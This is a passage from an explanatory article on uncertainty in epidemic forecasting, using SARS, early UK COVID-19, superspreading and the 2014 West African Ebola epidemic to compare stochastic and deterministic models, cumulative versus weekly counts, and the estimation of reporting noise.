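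The sixfold figure also includes a good deal of parameter uncertainty, because the pessimistic path takes the upper limit of ρ(t) every day. Growth compounds, so if ρ is 10% higher throughout, the seventh generation has nearly twice as many cases on average (1.1^7 = 1.95). The path also depends only on the date, so the reruns leave out the earlier controls and more cautious behaviour that an outbreak heading for six times the real size would probably have brought.

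The starting point also matters, because by day 60 the case counts already reflected much of the chance variation in the early generations. In the supplement to the 2022 preprint of the same study, Penn and colleagues show that when the past infection times are known, the remaining variance is the sum of the variances of the chains that the known cases start. When there are many chains, the chance differences between them largely cancel out.

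A calculation with Poisson infections shows roughly how large this effect is. If ρ stays at 0.83, one newly infected person leads to an average of 4.9 further cases before the chain ends, with a standard deviation of 13. A hundred such people lead to an average of 488, with a standard deviation of 130, so the standard deviation falls from 270% of the average to 27%. The larger number of people does not reduce the uncertainty about ρ. If ρ were 0.38, the same hundred people would lead to an average of only 61 further cases.

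A ratio of 1.3 is small compared with a factor of six, but it isn't negligible. If chance and the unknown rate are independent sources of uncertainty, and the ratio applies to the standard deviation, chance contributed about 83% as much uncertainty as the unknown rate, since √(1 + 0.83²) = 1.3. If the forecast distribution is roughly normal, a 95% interval that left out chance would contain the outcome only about 87% of the time.

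Even so, the ratio of 1.3 may overstate the share due to chance, because holding ρ constant after day 60 leaves out any later change in behaviour or policy. Allowing for such changes would widen the band that excludes chance and bring the ratio closer to 1.

### The United Kingdom in early 2020

For their second example, Penn and colleagues imagined a forecaster on 16 March 2020 with no reliable count of COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom. They simulated an epidemic from 31 January using values that were largely known by mid-March, including an R0 between 2 and 4 and a death rate of 0.9% of infections. When they included both chance and parameter uncertainty, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths by 16 March as it did. Parameter uncertainty alone gave a narrower range, but that range also included the actual number of deaths.

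They also modelled a halt to all transmission on 17 March. People already infected could still die, and the upper limit on deaths was still 2.5 times the actual number, even though transmission had in reality continued. Chance in transmission after 17 March could not have affected that limit, so any process noise in the number of infections came from the previous six weeks.

The fourfold figure, like the sixfold one, is an upper limit divided by an actual outcome, and it doesn't measure how much of the excess came from chance. The range for R0 is very wide, and doubling R0 multiplies the average size of the sixth generation by 2^6, or 64. Starting from a single introduction also maximises the effect of chance. Travellers brought the virus into the country many times, and with several independent chains the early random variation would have partly averaged out. The calculation is still useful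 as a reasonable worst case for a country with almost no data, and Penn and colleagues recommend using it that way. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts made from a good record of recent cases.

### When the claim holds

Penn and colleagues accept that chance would matter less if the reproduction number stayed above 1 for a long time. They cite Barbour and Reinert, who proved that chance affects a large epidemic only through its early delay. But Penn and colleagues argue that such long periods are rare in practice because immunity, behaviour and control measures keep the number near 1.

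The supplement supports the distinction. In a growing epidemic, the variance rises with the square of the mean, so the standard deviation due to chance settles at a fixed percentage of the mean. In a declining epidemic, the variance is proportional to the mean, so that percentage grows as cases fall. If the mean drops to a quarter, the standard deviation halves, which doubles it relative to the mean.

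This makes one of their general statements too strong, namely that forecasts without chance understate the risk more severely as the forecast horizon lengthens or the epidemic grows. The missing uncertainty does increase in absolute numbers of cases, but it shrinks relative to parameter uncertainty during sustained growth. In the earlier two-week projection from 44 infectious people, chance and the unknown growth rate contributed about equally to the uncertainty. After 60 days of unchecked growth, the uncertainty from chance has levelled off at 34%, while an error of one standard error in the growth rate (0.02 per day) makes the projection wrong by a factor of 3.3.

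The claim is strongest for small outbreaks and for forecasts made when R is near or below 1, as it was for SARS after day 60. Penn and colleagues also note that real contact networks and geography restrict the routes of transmission, which would make the model's variance too high, and that the model leaves out cultural and behavioural differences, which could make its variance too low.

### Superspreading and the parameter k

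The Poisson calculations above assume that everyone is equally infectious on average. SARS was far from this. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, gave each infected person an individual reproduction number, the average number of people that this particular person would infect. These values follow a gamma distribution with mean R and shape k, and the actual number infected is a Poisson draw around the person's own value. The result is a negative binomial distribution with variance

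R + R²/k

This is the formula used for overdispersed case counts, but k now describes differences between people rather than between days. A small k means that most people infect nobody and a few infect many. In the SIR model with exponential infectious periods, k is 1. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated k at 0.16 for SARS in Singapore.

*Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* re-estimated k from 16 sets of outbreak data. The median estimates ranged from 0.03 for MERS, another coronavirus disease, to 0.85 for one COVID-19 outbreak. Estimates for SARS were fairly consistent across outbreaks, while those for COVID-19 varied a lot.

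In the next table, R stays at 1.5 and only k changes. The last column gives the eventual standard deviation as a percentage of the average for an epidemic starting from 44 cases, calculated generation by generation.

| k | People who infect nobody | Chance that an outbreak from one case dies out | Eventual uncertainty from chance, 44 initial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (no individual variation) | 22% | 42% | 21% |
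| 1 | 40% | 67% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 77% | 43% |
| 0.16 | 69% | 90% | 69% |

Penn and colleagues stress that uncertainty can be large without superspreading, and the Poisson row supports this. They also call superspreading less important than explosive growth, but that understates its role for a disease like SARS, where a k of 0.16 gives about ten times the variance of the Poisson case. In their supplement, they compare two epidemics with the same average, one Poisson and one in which several infections can happen at once. They find that the extra variance grows at least as fast as the square of the average, so it doesn't average out in a large epidemic.

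Superspreading also matters late in an outbreak. In the example with 100 newly infected people and a ρ of 0.83, a k of 0.16 raises the standard deviation of further cases from 130 to about 320, or 66% of the average. A forecaster who used the Poisson version would think chance added little to the uncertainty from the unknown rate, even though a single large cluster could reverse weeks of decline.

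According to *Estimating the Epidemic Size of Superspreading Coronavirus Outbreaks in Real Time*, one infected man spent the night of 19 March at Hong Kong's Amoy Gardens apartment complex, and investigators later linked 311 laboratory-confirmed cases to his stay. That was nearly a fifth of the city's total of about 1,750.

A model can treat a cluster like this as chance or as a change in a parameter. In Penn and colleagues' fit, ρ(t) has two main peaks that match the major transmission events, so the fit treats at least part of the clustering as a change in the rate. Any rerun with that ρ(t) repeats the high-transmission periods on the same dates, with random variation added. *Temporal Variability and Social Heterogeneity in Disease Transmission* (Cori, Boëlle and colleagues, 2009) instead builds superspreading events into a stochastic model of the same outbreak. It also separates healthcare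 workers, who made up 27% of cases, from hospital patients and the general population.

The forecast depends on how the modeller explains a sudden jump in cases. If the modeller attributes the jump to a higher transmission rate and holds that rate constant, projected cases climb steeply. If the modeller treats it as one rare event, the projection returns to the previous trend once the people infected in the cluster have passed on their own infections, but its interval must be wide enough to allow for another cluster like Amoy Gardens.

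## Ebola in West Africa, 2014: intervals that were too narrow

Guinea reported 49 cases of Ebola virus disease on 22 March 2014. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues report in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had recorded 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths by the end of the epidemic. For most of 2014, the main public data were national case counts from the World Health Organization (WHO). Modellers in many countries fitted equations to these counts to estimate R0 and project how large the epidemic would become.

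### R0 to two decimal places, and 1.4 million cases

Some of the early estimates had very narrow confidence intervals. In *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, Althaus (2014) estimated R0 at 1.51 in Guinea (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.52), 1.59 in Liberia (1.57 to 1.60) and 2.53 in Sierra Leone (2.41 to 2.67). Althaus fitted deterministic SEIR equations to the cumulative numbers of cases and deaths, and treated each total as an independent Poisson count. But successive totals mostly counted the same cases. Guinea's total was 579 on 18 August and 607 on 20 August, and Althaus used the two as separate evidence even though nearly all the cases in the second were already in the first.

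The best-known projection came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used a spreadsheet model to project 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. They assumed no further intervention and no change in behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials.

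The correction was a single factor of 2.5. Meltzer and colleagues derived it by comparing the number of hospital beds the model predicted Ebola patients would occupy on 28 August with experts' estimates of the beds actually in use. They warned that the factor could change over time and differ between regions, and that the bed count might miss patients turned away from full treatment units. Imperial College London (2026) faced the same problem in May 2026, during an outbreak of the related Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its researchers used two independent methods, one based on suspected deaths, and estimated 400 to 900 cases, but could not rule out more than 1,000.

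Meltzer and colleagues gave no confidence interval. They described the gap between the uncorrected and corrected figures as the potential range of uncertainty, but that gap covers only under-reporting. Uncertainty about the growth rate was at least as large. They reported that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days and projected 6,000 reported cases there by 30 September. After another 112 days, 6,000 cases would become about 290,000 if they doubled every 20 days, or 1.06 million if they doubled every 15 days, before any correction for unreported cases.

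The modellers adjusted the model's inputs until its curve matched the reported cases by eye, then checked it against about two weeks of new data. For Liberia, the model gave 2,618 cases by 9 September, and the reported total was 2,407. The 9% error is less impressive than it sounds because it is an error in a running total. Liberia had already reported 1,082 cases by 20 August, so nearly half the cases in the test were also in the data used for fitting.

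The uncorrected projection of 550,000 was 19 times the final count for all three countries. Its main assumption turned out to be false, so the gap doesn't make it a failed forecast. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely once planned measures were in place. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the agency's later, different estimates to new treatment units, home-care kits, community education and changes in behaviour. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably helped bring about the international response. Aaron King, an ecologist quoted in the University of Michigan's *faulty modeling studies led to overstated predictions of Ebola outbreak* (2015), agrees that the simple models rightly alerted the world.

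Nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened without a response, so nobody can check the coverage of a scenario like this one. The narrow intervals for R0 are easier to test with simulated epidemics.

### Why running totals give false precision

Five weeks of invented data are enough to show the problem with running totals.

| Week | Expected cases | Reported cases | Error | Expected total | Reported total | Error in total |
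|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | +5 | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | −2 | 44 | 47 | +3 |
| 3 | 29 | 30 | +1 | 73 | 77 | +4 |
| 4 | 35 | 32 | −3 | 108 | 109 | +1 |
| 5 | 42 | 44 | +2 | 150 | 153 | +3 |

The weekly errors alternate in sign, but the errors in the totals are all positive. The five extra cases from the first week stay in every later total. If the weekly errors are independent and have the same variance, the errors in the totals for weeks s and t (s < t) have a correlation of √(s/t), which is 0.95 for weeks 10 and 11.

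A fit to running totals that assumes independent errors counts the same random variation many times over. It also underestimates the noise, because running totals are smooth and lie close to almost any reasonable curve. For an outbreak with the same expected number of cases every week, a straight line fitted by least squares to 39 weekly running totals has a slope nearly as accurate as an estimate from the weekly counts, but the usual formula gives a standard error about 12 times too small. The effect is weaker in a growing outbreak, because the most recent weeks make up more of each total.

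King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested the practice on simulated epidemics that resembled the one in Guinea. They used a stochastic SEIR model with an R0 of 1.4, ten people infected at the start and a 20% chance that a case would be reported. Each simulation ran for 39 weeks. They generated 500 data sets at each of three levels of reporting noise. For a week with 100 expected reports, the standard deviation of the reported count was 10 (a Poisson count), 46 or 71. They then fitted the deterministic version of the model to each data set twice, once to the weekly counts and once to the running totals.

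Weekly counts and running totals both gave estimates of R0 that were about right on average, since they grow at the same rate early in an epidemic. Estimates of reporting noise were accurate with weekly counts but far too low with running totals. Running totals also gave much narrower intervals for R0. Their nominal 99% intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

### Accumulated data or deterministic equations?

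In the simulation, the modeller made two errors, using deterministic equations for a random epidemic and fitting them to cumulative case counts. To separate the effects of these errors, King and colleagues fitted both the stochastic and the deterministic model to weekly and to cumulative counts from the real epidemic, using WHO data up to the report of 1 October 2014. The table gives their 95% intervals for R0.

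| Country | Stochastic, weekly counts | Deterministic, weekly counts | Stochastic, running totals | Deterministic, running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.1–1.3 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.2–1.24 |
| Liberia | 1.7–2.2 | 1.7–2.2 | 1.9–2.1 | 1.9–2.1 |
| Sierra Leone | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.25–1.31 |

The intervals were too narrow mainly because the models were fitted to running totals. In Liberia, using running totals cut the width of the interval from 0.5 to 0.2 with either model, while switching from the stochastic model to the deterministic one made no visible difference. The stochastic model was fitted to running totals only for this comparison. Nobody would do this in practice, because simulated totals with independent errors can fall from one week to the next.

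The estimates of reporting noise fell even more. When either model was fitted to weekly counts, the estimated noise in Liberia, beyond ordinary Poisson variation, was nearly half the expected count. When the deterministic model was fitted to running totals, the estimate was 14%. In Sierra Leone it fell from about 20% to 3%. Some of this drop is legitimate, since a total of many weeks has a smaller percentage error than a single week's count, but it is a mistake to use the smaller figure to forecast weekly cases.

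The deterministic equations did much less harm here than in the simulated town of 1,000, which had no observation noise. Ebola reports were so noisy that reporting errors probably hid most of the process noise. Similar intervals don't prove that either method has the right coverage.

Small differences between intervals for R0 become large differences between forecasts. With the incubation and infectious periods that King and colleagues used, an R0 of 1.25 to 1.31 means that weekly cases grow by 9% to 11% a week. After 13 weeks, the upper end of the projection is 1.3 times the lower end. An R0 of 1.2 to 1.4 means growth of 7% to 14% a week, which makes the upper end 2.3 times the lower after the same period. Chance in transmission and reporting noise widen the forecast further. In King and colleagues' plot for Sierra Leone, the 95% forecast band from the stochastic model fitted to weekly counts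 was much wider than the one from the deterministic model fitted to running totals.

### A check that exposed a poor model

Fitting a stochastic model is harder than fitting a curve, because many different random epidemics could have produced the same reports. King and colleagues used a method that simulates thousands of epidemics at once. After each week's report, it makes more copies of the runs that match the data and drops those that do not. How well the runs match gives the likelihood of the parameter values, and the method then adjusts those values to raise the likelihood. All the likelihood calculations for R0 took about 3.6 hours on a cluster of 100 processors. That is a modest amount of computing for an international emergency, and King and colleagues conclude that speed is no longer a good reason to use deterministic models.

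With a stochastic model, researchers can also check whether the real epidemic looks like a typical simulation. King and colleagues simulated 500 epidemics from each fitted model, then calculated the correlation between one week's cases and the next week's in each simulation and in the real data. In Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, the correlation was higher in the real data than in nearly all of the simulations, so real case counts moved more smoothly from week to week than the model could explain.

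This probably happened because the epidemic departed from the SEIR pattern for weeks at a time. The fitted model could account for much of that departure only as independent weekly reporting noise, so its simulations were too jagged. Maps of daily cases showed local hotspots that flared up and faded, whereas the model assumes that everyone in a country mixes evenly. The model for Sierra Leone passed the correlation test, but its fit looked less convincing when King and colleagues added further checks, including correlations after removing the growth trend.

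This is a strong argument for stochastic models even where they barely change the interval for R0. A smooth curve through running totals nearly always looks like a good fit, so the modeller has no warning that the model is wrong. King and colleagues made four recommendations:

1. Fit models to raw, disaggregated data where possible, and never to running totals.
2. If an assumption such as independent errors has to be broken, check carefully what effect this has.
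3. Avoid forecasts based on deterministic models, because they can't represent uncertainty accurately.
4. Prefer stochastic models in most circumstances, and compare their simulations with the real data afterwards.

The first recommendation is very well supported by the evidence and is the easiest to follow, since a modeller can recover weekly counts from running totals by subtraction. King and Ionides (2025) still teach it to students in *Lesson 7*. The third recommendation goes further than the Ebola results alone support, because the deterministic model gave almost the same R0 intervals as the stochastic model when fitted to weekly counts.

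### Growth rates that differ by luck alone

In *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2018) asked how precisely anyone could have known R0 in the summer of 2014. They first simulated epidemics with known parameters. Their model included transmission from people who had died but were not yet buried, and cases doubled every 14.6 days on average. They ran it 10,000 times, starting each run with one infectious person, and kept the roughly 58% of runs that reached 50 cases. They then measured the growth rate over the next six weeks, as an epidemiologist would.

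The middle 95% of the measured doubling times ranged from 12 to 21 days. The runs differed only by chance, since all of them had the same parameters and no reporting errors. The spread was wider when measurement started at fewer cases, which fits the earlier result that most of the uncertainty from chance comes from the first few generations.

To get an interval for R0, they turned the calculation round:

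1. Measure the growth rate in the real data.
2. Choose a candidate value of R0 and simulate 10,000 epidemics with it.
3. Measure the growth rate in each simulation in exactly the same way.
4. Keep the candidate if the real growth rate falls within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.
5. Repeat for other values. The interval consists of all the candidates that survive.

For the three countries, they used data up to 7 September 2014, starting when each country had at least 50 cases. They also varied the share of transmission occurring after death from 10% to 40%, because this share was poorly known and affects the generation interval.

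The resulting 95% interval for Guinea was 1.04 to 1.42, around an estimate of 1.24. It is 19 times as wide as Althaus's interval. Taylor and colleagues consider even this a lower limit on the real uncertainty, because they added no reporting noise to the simulations.

They used cumulative counts, which King and colleagues advise against. The choice is defensible here because the width of the interval comes from the differences between simulated epidemics, and the simulated totals contain the same correlated errors as the real ones. Cumulative counts cause problems only when the modeller calculates the interval as though those errors were independent.

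Taylor and colleagues also projected cases eight weeks ahead, assuming no further control measures. The later counts fell within the projected range for Guinea and Sierra Leone but far below it for Liberia. The likely explanations are that people had changed their behaviour, control measures had begun to work, or the epidemic had a different structure from the model. Their method allowed for chance and an uncertain generation interval, but the simulated transmission rate stayed constant.

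### When a deterministic fit is good enough

Whether a deterministic fit is adequate depends on which quantity the modeller wants to estimate. *Noise Is Not Error* (Romero-Severson, Ribeiro and Castro, 2018) compared deterministic and stochastic fits to the first ten weeks of Ebola cases in individual counties, with both models allowing for reporting noise. The estimated average growth rate was 0.62 per week (95% interval 0.53 to 0.73) with the deterministic model and 0.59 (0.52 to 0.67) with the stochastic one, so either model was adequate for estimating the average.

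The standard deviation between county growth rates was 0.16 in the deterministic fit and 0.03 in the stochastic fit. Real differences between counties accounted for 88% of the variation in case numbers after ten weeks under the first estimate but 21% under the second, with chance accounting for the rest. A health ministry that relied on the deterministic fit might spend money looking for reasons Ebola spread faster in some counties when the differences were mostly due to chance.

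Romero-Severson and colleagues found the same bias in simulated data, where more counties or longer records only narrowed the deterministic interval around the wrong value. But their Ebola result is less certain than the two percentages suggest. The stochastic interval for the standard deviation ran from 0 to 0.15, and 0.15 would attribute about 87% of the variation to real differences between counties. The data were therefore compatible with either no differences or large ones.

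Adding chance to a deterministic fit can still leave intervals too narrow. In a 2014 forecast for Liberia and Sierra Leone, the best parameters were found with deterministic equations, then used in all 250 stochastic simulations up to 31 December. For Liberia, with no new interventions, the middle half of the runs had between 115,100 and 120,585 infections acquired in the community, a range of about 2% either side of the median. This range covers process noise but leaves out parameter uncertainty, because every run used the same parameters. The epidemic was already large, so chance had little effect on the total, and the growth rate mattered far more. If cases double every 20 days, a 5% error in the growth rate changes the result by about 17% after three months.

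### When the deterministic model's intervals were wider

A deterministic model can also produce prediction intervals that are too wide. *A Linear Noise Approximation for Stochastic Epidemic Models* (Fintzi, Wakefield and Minin, 2020) fitted deterministic and stochastic versions of one model to weekly confirmed and probable cases from the whole epidemic. The stochastic version approximates each week's random changes with a normal distribution on a log scale, which makes it much faster to fit than an exact simulation. It restarts the approximation every week from the current state of the epidemic, so it can follow local rises and falls.

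The deterministic model had wider prediction intervals and matched the data less well. It fitted one smooth curve to the entire epidemic in each country and treated any weekly deviation from that curve as reporting error. This made the estimated reporting noise large, which widened the interval for every week.

Suppose the fitted curve is at 100 cases a week, but actual cases stay near 130 for a month and then near 70 for a month. A deterministic model treats these swings as reporting noise with a standard deviation of about 30. Together with Poisson variation, this gives a 95% range of roughly 40 to 160 cases every week. In the first month, a stochastic model can estimate the epidemic's current level at about 130 cases a week. Its 95% range for the following week would be about 108 to 152 from Poisson variation, and slightly wider once new chance events in transmission are included.

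This result does not contradict King and colleagues, because the two comparisons concern different intervals. Fintzi and colleagues computed intervals for the same weekly counts they used to fit the models, which gave the stochastic model an advantage because its path was partly estimated from those counts. In a forecast several months ahead, no new counts would constrain the path, and the stochastic model's interval would widen as chance variation built up. King and colleagues also compared the stochastic model with a deterministic one fitted to running totals, which made the estimated reporting noise artificially small, whereas Fintzi and colleagues fitted both models to weekly counts.

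In simulations with weekly data, Fintzi and colleagues found that the deterministic model's credible intervals for R0 contained the true value too rarely. A model's interval for a parameter such as R0 can therefore be too narrow even when its prediction interval for next week's count is too wide.

### Differences that no single interval covered

The groups' estimates of R0 varied more than you would expect from most of their intervals. The next table adds the WHO Ebola Response Team's results, as Taylor and colleagues report them.

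| Source | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus | 1.51 (1.50–1.52) | 1.59 (1.57–1.60) | 2.53 (2.41–2.67) |
| WHO Ebola Response Team | 1.71 (1.44–2.01) | 1.83 (1.72–1.94) | 2.02 (1.79–2.26) |
| King and colleagues, stochastic model, weekly counts | 1.2 (1.1–1.3) | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1.24 (1.04–1.42) | 2.06 (1.93–2.27) | 1.71 (1.40–1.82) |
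| Fintzi and colleagues, stochastic model | 1.2 (1.1–1.5) | 1.9 (1.4–3.2) | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) |

For Sierra Leone, Althaus's interval does not overlap any of the others. The groups used data from different periods and meant slightly different things by R0. Althaus allowed transmission to fall steadily from the first case, so that R0 describes the very start of the outbreak. King and colleagues kept transmission constant, so their figure is closer to an average over the whole period. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which assumption about transmission is right.

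Assumptions about timing make a similar difference. In an SEIR model with exponentially distributed periods, a latent period averaging L days and an infectious period averaging D days, the growth rate r and R0 are linked by

R0 = (1 + rL)(1 + rD)

Althaus fixed L at 5.3 days and D at 5.61 days, using values from a 1995 outbreak in Congo. With these values, his R0 of 1.51 corresponds to an initial growth rate of 0.042 per day. With the averages that King and colleagues took from the 2014 epidemic, 11.4 and 7 days, the same growth rate gives an R0 of 1.9. The increase is about 40 times the distance from Althaus's estimate to either end of its interval. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 modelling publications, found that studies using the same data at about the same time reported different values of R0, and gives this kind of trade-off between parameters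 as one possible reason.

The assumption of exponential growth caused larger errors in long projections. According to Chowell and colleagues, most models overestimated the peak and final size of the epidemic, partly because they left out changes in behaviour and the clustering of cases in families, treatment centres and funerals. County and district data, which became public only in November 2014, after the main surge, showed that local outbreaks had usually slowed after a few generations of cases. National totals still appeared to grow exponentially because new outbreaks kept starting elsewhere. In the Guinean district of Gueckedou, where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Chowell and colleagues would therefore treat early projections beyond a few weeks as scenarios rather than forecasts.

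## Fourteen daily counts: what a coarse record can and cannot fix

Most Ebola modellers in 2014 worked from weekly or irregular totals. A small example gives an idea of how much precision daily counts would have added. Suppose an outbreak produces 100 cases in 14 days, and the expected daily count grows at r = 0.1 per day, from about 3 on the first day to 13 on the last. Assume for now that cases occur independently, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

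### What summing costs

Cases occur at a rate of a × e^(rt) at time t, and the modeller knows neither a nor r. Given the total number of cases N, each case time is an independent draw from a density proportional to e^(rt) over the 14 days. The log-likelihood of r is then

r × (sum of the case times) − N × ln ∫ e^(rt) dt

The Fisher information measures how sharply this function peaks. It is minus the second derivative with respect to r. The first term is a straight line in r, so it contributes nothing. The second derivative of the logarithm is the variance of a case time, V, so

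information on r = N × V

The standard error of r is about 1/√(information). As with fitting a straight line, points that are far apart fix the slope better than points that are close together. For a record of T days,

V = 1/r² − T² × e^(rT)/(e^(rT) − 1)²

With r = 0.1 and T = 14, V is 14.85 days squared. For 100 cases, the information is 1,485 and the standard error is 0.0260.

Now suppose the health agency sums cases over reporting intervals of w days. The modeller knows which interval each case belongs to but not when in the interval it occurred. The variance of case times has a part between intervals and a part within them, and summing destroys the second part. Cases are spread almost evenly within a short interval, and an even spread over w days has variance w²/12. The information becomes approximately

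N × (V − w²/12)

The next table uses the exact variance within each interval, which for a week is slightly below w²/12.

| Record | Variance lost (days²) | Standard error of r | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact case times | 0 | 0.0260 | 0.049–0.151 |
| 14 daily counts | 0.08 | 0.0260 | 0.049–0.151 |
| 7 two-day counts | 0.33 | 0.0262 | 0.049–0.151 |
| 2 weekly counts | 3.99 | 0.0303 | 0.041–0.159 |
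| One 14-day total | 14.85 | No estimate | None |

Daily counts are almost as good as exact times for estimating r. Weekly counts lose 27% of the information, which raises the standard error by 17%. With expected weekly counts of 33 and 67, the estimate of r is ln(67/33)/7 and its standard error is √(1/33 + 1/67)/7 = 0.030.

A 17% loss is small compared with the uncertainty already in the daily counts. They are compatible with a doubling time of 4.6 to 14 days, and the weekly counts with one of 4.3 to 17 days. Recording every case to the minute would leave the daily range unchanged, and halving that range would take four times as many cases.

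Weekly sums lose more precision when a week is long compared with the spread of case times. Over eight weeks at the same growth rate, they raise the standard error by only 2%. In an epidemic that doubles every three days, most cases fall in the last few days of the record, however long it is, so weekly sums always raise the standard error by at least 11%.

### Estimating the noise from the same points

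These standard errors assume Poisson counts. Real counts are usually overdispersed, and the modeller has to estimate the overdispersion from the same 14 counts. If the variance of each count is 4 times its mean, the standard error of r doubles.

To estimate the inflation, the modeller squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The modeller then divides this sum by the degrees of freedom, which are the number of counts minus the number of fitted parameters, here 14 − 2 = 12. If the sum is 48, the estimated inflation is 4.

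With twelve degrees of freedom, the estimate of the inflation is rough. Under the usual chi-squared approximation, the 95% range for the true value runs from 48/23.3 to 48/4.4, or about 2 to 11, so the standard error of r could be anything from 0.037 to 0.086. The approximation is unreliable when the first few days have only three or four expected cases each, so the real range is probably wider.

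An inflation of 4 also changes the conclusion about growth. The standard error becomes 0.052, and the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.18 to allow for uncertainty in the inflation. The resulting interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21, so unlike the Poisson interval, it does not rule out a shrinking outbreak.

The length of the reporting interval makes a large difference here. The table shows the range for the true inflation when the estimate is 4 and the modeller fits a single growth rate.

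| Record | Counts | Degrees of freedom | 95% range for the inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks, weekly | 2 | 0 | No estimate |
| 4 weeks, weekly | 4 | 2 | 1.1–158 |
| 8 weeks, weekly | 8 | 6 | 1.7–19 |
| 2 weeks, daily | 14 | 12 | 2.1–11 |
| 8 weeks, daily | 56 | 54 | 2.8–6.1 |

A fortnight of weekly data gives only two counts, and an exponential curve passes exactly through any two positive counts, so there are no residuals from which to estimate noise. The standard error of 0.0303 then depends entirely on the Poisson assumption, which the data cannot test. Fourteen weekly counts would give the same 12 degrees of freedom as 14 daily ones, but only if the growth rate stayed constant for more than three months, which the Ebola epidemic showed to be unlikely.

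With so few counts, the modeller has to use outside knowledge about noise, such as data from earlier outbreaks reported through the same system. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. In their simulations, Fintzi and colleagues used a prior under which the extra standard deviation, beyond Poisson variation, was probably between 1% and 123% of the expected count. A prior this wide avoids false confidence, but when the record is short, the resulting interval is very wide.

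Borrowed values also have to match the reporting interval. Suppose daily counts average 7 and follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 2.4, which gives a variance about 4 times the mean. If the noise is independent from day to day, the weekly total averages 49 with a standard deviation of 14, and the weekly k is about 17. If the same cause, such as a shortage of tests, affects the whole week, k stays at 2.4 and the standard deviation is 32. A modeller who knows only the daily k can't tell which weekly value to use in a forecast.

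### Process noise or reporting noise

Even a good estimate of the total noise would not show how much comes from the epidemic and how much from reporting. Many modern methods deal with this by modelling the two separately. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) calls this a hidden-state model. One distribution describes how unobserved quantities, including true infections and the reproduction number, change over time, and a second describes how reported cases arise from them. The structure is sound, but a single series of counts contains only the combined result of the two processes.

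In principle, a modeller can distinguish process noise from reporting errors, because process noise carries over from day to day and most reporting errors do not. But 14 days cover fewer than three generations if the generation interval is five days, and the correlation between errors on consecutive days has a standard error of about 1/√14, or 0.27. The correlation would need to exceed roughly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance.

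Suppose half the variance comes from process noise with a day-to-day correlation of 0.9 and half from independent reporting errors. The expected day-to-day correlation is then 0.45, which is too small to detect reliably from fourteen counts. Fitting the growth curve reduces it further, because a slow drift over two weeks looks much like a different growth rate. Reporting errors can also persist from day to day, for instance when a laboratory works through a backlog.

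Case counts also leave the size of the outbreak uncertain, because a large outbreak with poor detection can produce the same counts as a small one with good detection. Fintzi and colleagues simulated 500 outbreaks in which both the detection rate and the number of people at risk were unknown. After fitting, the 95% interval was typically 62% as wide as the prior range for the detection rate and 75% as wide for the number at risk, so the data added little information about either. The interval for the product of the two was only 18% as wide. They suggest combining case counts with a second source of data, such as deaths, to help estimate quantities that case counts alone fix poorly.

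Modellers often deal with this by assigning all the extra variation to one source. EpiFilter, a method that Steyn and colleagues describe, lets the reproduction number drift at random from day to day and treats reported cases as Poisson, so any variation beyond Poisson can appear only as a change in the reproduction number.

A US forecasting group made the opposite choice in 2020. Lin, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Daily Forecasting of New Cases for Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, produced new forecasts every day for the 15 most populous US metropolitan areas. Their main model had 25 differential equations, with states for people who were quarantined or practising social distancing. It was deterministic, and all variation around its curve went into independent negative binomial noise in each day's report. They estimated the size of that noise together with the transmission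 rate and the other unknown parameters. To make a forecast, they:

1. drew one set of parameters from those compatible with the data
2. solved the equations to get the expected count for each day
3. drew a reported count for each day from a negative binomial distribution around that value
4. repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results.

The band therefore covers parameter uncertainty and observation noise. Leaving out chance in transmission probably did little harm for metropolitan areas with millions of people once the epidemic was established. The independence assumption is harder to defend, because a change in behaviour can keep counts above or below the curve for weeks.

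Lin and colleagues made good use of this weakness by treating two consecutive daily counts above the 95% band as a sign that transmission had increased beyond what the model could explain. Phoenix had several such warnings before its rapid growth in June 2020, while New York City had none. When they allowed a second period of social distancing in the Phoenix model, the estimated share of people distancing fell from about 49% to 38%, starting around 24 May. The first warning after that date came on 2 June.

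They put the probability of two such counts in a row at less than 0.001 if the model was right. That figure assumes independent errors, which give a probability of 0.025², or about 0.06%. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 and are roughly normal, the probability rises to about 0.45%. Checking 15 areas for 60 days would then produce about four false alarms on average, instead of about 0.5. In a comparison of four areas where distancing seemed to have held, one still produced a warning. The method is a useful alarm, but its false alarm rate is probably higher than the stated probability.

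### The model's time step is a separate choice

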